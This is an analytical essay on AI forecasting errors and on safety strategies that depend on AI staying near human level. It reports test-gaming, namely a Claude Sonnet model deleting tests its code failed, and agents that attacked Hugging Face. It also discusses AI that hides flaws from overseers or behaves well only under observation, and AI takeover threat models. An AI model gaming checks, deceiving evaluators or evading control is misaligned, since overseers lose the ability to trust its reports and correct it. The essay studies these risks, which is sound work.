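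### How well earlier forecasts did

None of these people has a track record of predicting how long AI will stay near human level, since nobody has yet seen that period end. They can only point to forecasts of when AI would reach some level, and many of those predicted dates that were too late.

The best-known forecasting miss was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

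The superforecasters' 2.3% was a bad forecast, with a Brier score of 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible. The experts did little better, at 0.84. But one miss does not show that superforecasters are worse than other people at predicting AI. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 2.3% to each of a hundred unrelated events has a 90% chance of seeing at least one of them happen. Someone who gives 90% to every claim about AI would have scored 0.01 on this question, but would score 0.81 on every claim that turned out to be false.

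Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a larger and more informative set of forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts also underestimated it, but by less, while AI company leaders were a little too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen months.

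The largest forecasting errors were about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, which Todd cites, the median forecast was that AI would solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. A year later, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040, which is about 4% a year if spread evenly over those 15 years. AI solved one in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

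The panel also expected slow progress on time horizons. Experts and superforecasters gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the longest tasks that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. METR measured a model at 3 hours 6 minutes on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

These misses are not independent either. Todd attributes many of his own misses to uncertainty about whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Anyone who wrongly expected it to end would have underestimated progress in mathematics and programming as well as growth in company revenue, so a dozen misses may come from only one or two mistakes. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

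The AI Futures Project's forecasts have erred in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their *AI 2027* scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, after only three months. Frequent revision is reasonable when evidence arrives this fast, but a five-year plan should not depend on the latest median.

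### Forecasters who read the same report

Many people shortened their forecasts in November, but much of that agreement came from one METR report about one company, so it is weaker evidence than the number of people suggests. Mowshowitz wonders why people needed METR to tell them what Anthropic and OpenAI had already been saying about their own pace.

Suppose five forecasters each raise their probability that AI is about to take off from 10% to 50% after reading the same report. Each has treated the report as evidence that multiplies the odds by nine. Someone who also starts at 10% and counts the five forecasts as separate evidence would multiply the odds by nine five times and end up more than 99.9% certain. They should end up at 50%, because all five forecasts changed in response to the same report.

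The same caution applies to the several methods in the AI Futures Project's update. Two of them rely on the METR estimate, and another extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research work AI does. Their agreement on dates around 2027 is therefore weaker confirmation than the number of methods suggests. If progress were only 1.3 times the old pace, the bottom of METR's range, and AI still accounted for 80% of the speedup, AI would be speeding up progress by about 24% instead of 70%. Most of the November forecasts would lose their main support at the same time.

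## How the assumption changes strategies for building AGI

If the November forecasts are right and AI passes the best experts within a year or two, some plans for building AGI safely won't have enough time to work, while others will hardly change. A laboratory that wants to use human-level AI to prepare for stronger AI needs AI to stay near human level for some time, but it would benefit from running as many fast copies as it could. A regulator that plans to fix problems as they appear can accept very capable AI, as long as problems don't appear faster than it can fix them.

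### Human-level AI as a safety researcher

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI far smarter than themselves. The team planned to build a roughly human-level AI that could do safety research, then give it enough computing power to work on controlling the smarter systems. OpenAI gave itself four years to solve the core technical challenges but admitted that it was "not guaranteed to succeed", as Amadori, Behrens and colleagues note in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). Ten months after the announcement, OpenAI disbanded the team after a wave of resignations. Jan Leike, who had led it, accused the company of cutting corners on safety and giving the team too few resources.

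The idea outlived the team, and some simple arithmetic shows why it is attractive. Suppose that a few dozen people could solve the problem in fifty years. One argument among writers on AI safety is that a few hundred AIs, not much cleverer than those people but thinking 1,200 times as fast, should need less than a month. Speed alone would cut the time to

50 years / 1,200 ≈ 15 days

This plan requires the AIs' ability and behaviour to stay near human level while their speed and number go far beyond it. It also assumes nearly all of the work is thinking. If five of the fifty years went to training runs and other experiments that faster thinking could not shorten, the AIs would still need five years, and by then stronger AI might have arrived.

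The AI's ability has to stay near human level because people must check its results. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI could be both useful enough to solve alignment and weak enough to check. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, a post that disputes their certainty, quotes their argument that solving alignment would take a much deeper understanding of intelligence than anyone has now. An AI able to supply that understanding, they say, would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". Researchers could then hardly tell a correct solution from a wrong one, or an honest AI from a dishonest one.

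This is a serious objection to handing over the whole problem, but AI can help with smaller parts of it. Before leaving OpenAI, Leike contributed to research, published in 2024, that trained models to point out bugs in code to human reviewers. Code is an easy case because people can usually find out whether a program works. Mowshowitz worried that developers would come to rely on AI to evaluate AI, and that each round of training would amplify the errors the models shared. The scores would look good while people still understood what was going on, which would tempt developers to continue after people had stopped understanding it.

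If the assumption is wrong about how the AI behaves, the plan does harm. An AI that wanted its successors to share its own goals could hide the flaws it was supposed to find, and a laboratory that trusted its reports would become more confident without being any safer.

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, sees present models as worth studying as well as using. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He believes a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because learning about dangerous AI from the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. Unlike OpenAI's 2023 plan, his includes slowing AI down to gain that time.

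### Whether a few years of human-level AI would help

MIRI's essay *The Problem* originally claimed that once AI can do a task at all, it vastly outperforms people at that task almost immediately, which would leave almost no period when AI is near human level. Readers objected that this was false of chess, essay writing and programming, among other things. One of the essay's defenders agreed that the sentence was hyperbole and suggested saying instead that within a handful of years, people usually can no longer compete. The defender thought the core argument would still hold after this change.

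A critic replied that the change would make the argument for AI takeover much more complicated. If AIs about as good as people at programming, AI research and computer security existed for several years before vastly superhuman AI arrived, everyone could see what was happening, especially employees of AI companies, and the earlier AIs could help with safety research. The critic estimated that three such years would make takeover about a third as likely.

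The first of two answers from MIRI's side was that human-level AI would speed up work on more capable AI at least as much as work on safety, and that companies have stronger incentives to work on capability. If both kinds of research go ten times as fast, the human-level period lasts a tenth as long, and no more safety work gets done before it ends.

The second answer would apply even if progress were slow. Someone who raises a dragon in a city can learn a lot from it while it is small, but those lessons have to carry over to an animal that can burn the city down. It makes no difference whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow. The defender supposed that two dozen things change between an AI that is too weak to take over and one that is strong enough. Researchers might see early signs of twelve of them and imagine another six in advance, which leaves six. If each of these independently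 had a 10% chance of defeating the safety methods, the chance that at least one did so would be

1 − 0.9^6 ≈ 0.47

With a 1% chance for each, it would be about 6%. The dragon comparison shows why surprises are possible, but it gives no information about how likely each one is to be fatal, which the size of the risk depends on.

The critics made a similar point. A machine built in America usually works in Australia, so anyone who argues that conditions will be different must also say which differences matter. The critics accepted that deliberate deception is one. An AI that is hiding its aims will behave well until it expects to win, so its good behaviour beforehand proves little. One critic thought that, without such deception, methods that had prevented cheating in AIs up to those able to replace AI researchers would probably work for one more tenfold increase in effective compute. That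 increase would take about a year at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate.

A defender answered that the methods were already failing, because a Claude Sonnet model was deleting tests that its code had failed instead of fixing the code. The evidence from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face, is worse. This does not refute the critics' reasoning, which assumed methods that work, but it shows that developers have not met that condition.

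The defender conceded that if the critics were right about the technical problem, two more years of testing might be enough, and the world could perhaps get those years by less drastic means than halting superintelligence altogether. But the defender did not believe two years would be enough.

### A plan that needs 24 months

Suppose a laboratory has a safety plan that takes 24 months and depends on AI staying near human level throughout. With time horizons doubling every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, the plan would have to survive

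24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7 doublings, and 2^6.7 ≈ 100

An AI that could complete 27-hour tasks half the time at the start could do the same for 2,700-hour tasks at the end. For a person working full time, that is an increase from about three and a half days to nearly sixteen months.

A hundredfold rise in time horizon does not make the AI a hundred times as intelligent. Plenty of people can complete a sixteen-month project, so judged only by the length of its tasks, the later AI might still be within the human range. METR's longest horizons are also for tasks with checkable answers, whereas much safety research depends on judgment. Time horizon doesn't measure how fast the AI works, how many copies are running or whether it is honest about what it has done. The number of copies would probably grow too. If the cost of running a given AI fell fourfold a year, the same budget would pay for sixteen times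 as many copies after two years.

The laboratory would do better to work out how much change its methods can tolerate. If they would still work after two doublings, it has 7.2 months. To make two doublings last 24 months, developers would have to slow progress to 30% of its present rate. The laboratory could also divide its plan into stages and retest its methods after every doubling, but each stage would have to produce something useful within four months.

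### Adapting as problems appear

Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as normal technology leads to a strategy of adapting to problems as they appear and making society better at recovering from them. Much of this strategy works however capable AI is. A hospital that keeps a backup of its records on a disconnected disk can restore them after an attack, whether the attacker was an amateur hacker or a superintelligence.

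Adaptation depends much more on speed, because people have to learn from one failure before a worse one arrives. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine twentieth-century history happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had had to decide in 24 hours. The problem would be the same if technology kept its usual pace but everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

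The law requires some of the delay. The American drug regulator must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, and the meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech covid vaccine took place almost a month after the trial results came out. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello to another tree.

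If AI-driven change becomes too fast, regulators will keep writing rules for systems that companies have already replaced. Measures that act automatically, such as circuit breakers and spending limits, would work better than measures that need a committee's decision. But recovery also requires the damage to be limited. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. The damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Rich countries could recover from one such attack, but they might not recover from a second one by a stronger group three months later.

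### Making near-human AI a legal limit

Aguirre wants governments to keep AI near human level by law. The proposal, in Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, starts from three properties: autonomy, generality and very high capability. An auction bot is autonomous but narrow, a small language model is general but weak, and AlphaGo was extremely capable, but only at Go. Aguirre would allow systems with one of these properties, and systems with two if developers took great care. Governments would forbid systems that are strong in all three and cap the computing power available for AI. General systems could reach human level but not exceed it.

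This strategy depends on whether governments can detect and stop anyone who goes further, not on whether AI would level off if left alone. If one company or country successfully broke the rule, everyone else could face a superintelligence with only tools to defend themselves.

Limiting the ability of each system would also not settle the other parts of the near-human assumption. Aguirre sees no need for "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses", and a cap on computing power would limit the number of copies as well as their ability. But Aguirre would also let developers combine several components, none of them close to AGI, into a larger system that is general and highly capable. A company could use this exception to build what the law is meant to prevent. As a safeguard, Aguirre would require that people be able to follow what the components are doing and make the important decisions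 themselves. Both become harder as the system gets faster.

Where a system does act alone, Aguirre asks for a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The best reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always shut the program down. Developers can already prove such things about short programs. A sound proof would still hold if the AI were more capable than expected, so this part of the proposal depends less than the rest on AI staying near human level.

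Aguirre wrote in 2025 that people can probably manage these tools, at least while they remain comparable to "today's most cutting-edge systems". Time horizons have grown many times over since then. Governments that want to rely on Aguirre's judgment would therefore have to set the limit below what companies already sell, or find new evidence that people can manage the stronger systems.

The strategy also has a drawback, which Aguirre acknowledges. Medical researchers with good tools would find cures more slowly than superintelligence might. Aguirre argues that if the world waits until it can build stronger AI safely, "almost everyone" will still benefit. The exceptions are people who die before then. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and Amodei gives this as a reason to build AI quickly enough to matter.

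### Slowing down without stopping

In September, Amodei proposed a middle course with three steps. Companies would first give independent evaluators employee-like access, which bank supervisors sometimes have at banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

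In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It would also block the training or release of models that pass certain ability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei still rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company may extend it if safety work has not gone well enough by January.

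Under the speed limit, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could grow over time. Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days almost laughably inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of models separate us from AI that nobody can stop, and that no progress happens during each wait. Six 14-day waits would then gain 84 days. The table also applies his method to the longer periods and compares one wait with METR's trend.

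| Waiting period | Rise in time horizon over one wait, at METR's rate | Time gained over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 9% | Under 3 months |
| 60 days | 46% | About 12 months |
| 90 days | 77% | About 18 months |

The longer waits would gain roughly the lower half of the "extra year or two" that Amodei wants. Even that estimate is too high, because researchers would keep working during each wait and could use the previous model. Häggström mainly objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors have to do the same, whereas Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless.

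The wait covers only capabilities research, so Anthropic can use a new model for safety research straight away. This partly answers MIRI's objection that human-level AI would help both kinds of research equally. Two weeks is a very short head start, but three months could be enough for a fast AI to do useful work, if people could check it in time.

Other critics doubt that the companies should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to the September essay. That is encouraging if they meant it, but it might worry anyone who expects companies to write weak rules for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's belief that a leading company can draw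 others into a "race to the top" on safety, because by staying in the lead Anthropic also draws them into a faster race towards superintelligence.

Pacing does not assume that AI will stay near human level without intervention, but it does assume that evaluators can tell whether a model is safe. They can do this only if the model is simple enough to understand and behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. If models learn to behave well only when someone is watching, a slower schedule will give evaluators more time, but they may see no reason to use it. Delaying the next model also does not limit copies of the current one. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly instances of a single model that OpenAI had already trained.

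### Shulman's economy after AGI

Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas have influenced leaders of AI companies, starts from human-level ability for a different reason. In a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, he asks what would happen if computers could do the work of top professionals on about 20 watts, the power a human brain uses.

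Sunlight reaches the Earth with thousands of times the power that people now use. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would provide about a million watts per person, enough to run 50,000 artificial brains for each of us. If each did work worth $100 an hour and never slept, their annual output per person would be worth

50,000 × 8,760 × $100 ≈ $44 billion

at today's prices, a little below the $50 billion that Shulman quotes after rounding up. Prices for such work would collapse long before then, so the figure is better read as a quantity of labour than as anyone's future income.

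Shulman's calculation does not depend on superhuman ability. His interviewer asked whether larger artificial brains might bring rapidly diminishing returns, as in forecasting. Shulman replied that an economy a trillion times as large might extend local storm forecasts by only a week or so, but that this would not stop anyone from building a million times as many machines. He called the most skilled people "a lower bound" for what the software could do.

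Mowshowitz called the scenario "a vision of AGI without ASI" (artificial superintelligence) and complained that Shulman assumed normality where he shouldn't. A reader defended the scenario as exploratory engineering, a forecast "of optionality, not of actuality" that involves working out what people could do with at least a certain level of technology.

The defence works for energy and output, since better AI would not reduce the amount of sunlight or make robots harder to build. It works less well for the claim that each person could afford hundreds of machine helpers, because that depends on people keeping control of the machines, which stronger AI could prevent. Another reader argued that even AI that follows instructions might not leave people in charge of their own lives, because it is straightforward to train an AI to make people fall in love with it, but much less clear how to train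 one to protect them from this.

Shulman's scenario also contains a reason to expect superintelligence. In it, the number of outstanding AI researchers rises from about 10,000 to 10 million or more, which enormously accelerates AI progress. A government could use his figures to plan its electricity supply, but it should not conclude from them that AI will stay at the level he assumes.

### Three doctrines and their policies

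Amadori and colleagues sort expert opinion into three doctrines. All of them allow for rapid automation, but they lead to very different policies.

| Doctrine | What it expects | What a government that believes it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence arrives soon, and whoever builds it can control it | Try to build it first, then use the lead to stop rivals |
| Extinction | Superintelligence arrives soon, and nobody can control it | Stop everyone from building it |
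| Replacement | AI takes over much human work but leaves states and markets in place | Compete as in other industries, and protect people who lose their jobs |

The replacement doctrine relies most on the assumption that AI stays near human level, though not always on the part about ability. Some of its supporters expect AI to do nearly all jobs, but their view still requires that AI give no country an overwhelming military advantage and that people continue to own and buy things. The dominance and extinction doctrines mostly agree about how capable AI will become but disagree about whether people can control it. Evidence that AI is moving beyond human level would therefore count against the replacement doctrine, but it would not help a government choose between the other two.

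Few people fit into just one row. Amadori and colleagues place optimistic essays by Altman and Amodei under replacement, but they also quote Amodei in support of dominance and cite his estimate of a 10% to 25% chance of catastrophe. They worry most about governments holding different doctrines. For example, one country might treat AI as normal industrial competition while its rival sees the same factories and data centres as a threat to its own survival.

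### Optimists who expect superintelligence

Some people are optimistic about AI without assuming that it will stay near human level. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025) accepts that there is no ceiling at human level and says that many people deny this because they want it to be false. The author still thinks that aligning AI, or getting it to pursue the goals people intend, is easier than MIRI believes, and places most hope in strategies that do not require a halt. Amodei also expects AI to pass people "in domain after domain" and believes that careful developers can make the risks very small.

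If these optimists are wrong, they are probably wrong about how AI will behave. A superintelligence that reliably did what people wanted could help with most of the problems it created, including the technical problem of controlling its successors. Their hope could therefore hold even if AI far exceeds human ability, but evidence that training leaves AI with the wrong goals counts against it.

Even well-behaved superintelligence might come too late for some problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who expect AI far smarter than people, argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that countries can agree to share power only while none of them is sure of winning, because a country with a decisive lead has little reason to sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, adds that nobody has a good plan for what to do with aligned superintelligence. Many people say they don't want to hand the future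 over to AI, but there will be strong pressure to do so, and the known alternatives may look worse.

### Assuming superintelligence too soon

A government can also do harm by expecting superintelligence earlier than it comes. Under the dominance doctrine, a lead of a few months could be decisive, so a government that expected superintelligence next year might skip safety tests, concentrate power in one company or attack a rival's AI programme. If superintelligence were twenty years away, the government would have taken these risks for a few months' lead in an ordinary technology. Its rivals might respond by doing the same, which would start a real race.

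The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Amadori and colleagues quote at length, argued that the supposed race between the United States and China began largely as a fiction. The story was told mostly in the West, while the companies actually racing towards AGI were mostly American and competing with each other. Some of the people telling it stood to gain investment or lighter regulation. This is a reason to ask who benefits from the claim that there is no time for safety, though it does not show that superintelligence is far off.

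Premature alarm could also do harm. A strict limit on AI would delay useful medicine, and if the expected danger failed to appear for a decade, voters might refuse to support a second limit when they needed one. Amadori and colleagues answer that governments cannot wait for consensus about superintelligence, because by then it may be too late to negotiate. That is a good argument for starting talks and building ways to verify an agreement, which would do little harm if the forecasts turned out to be wrong, but a much weaker one for attacking another country's data centres, which might start a war that could not be undone.
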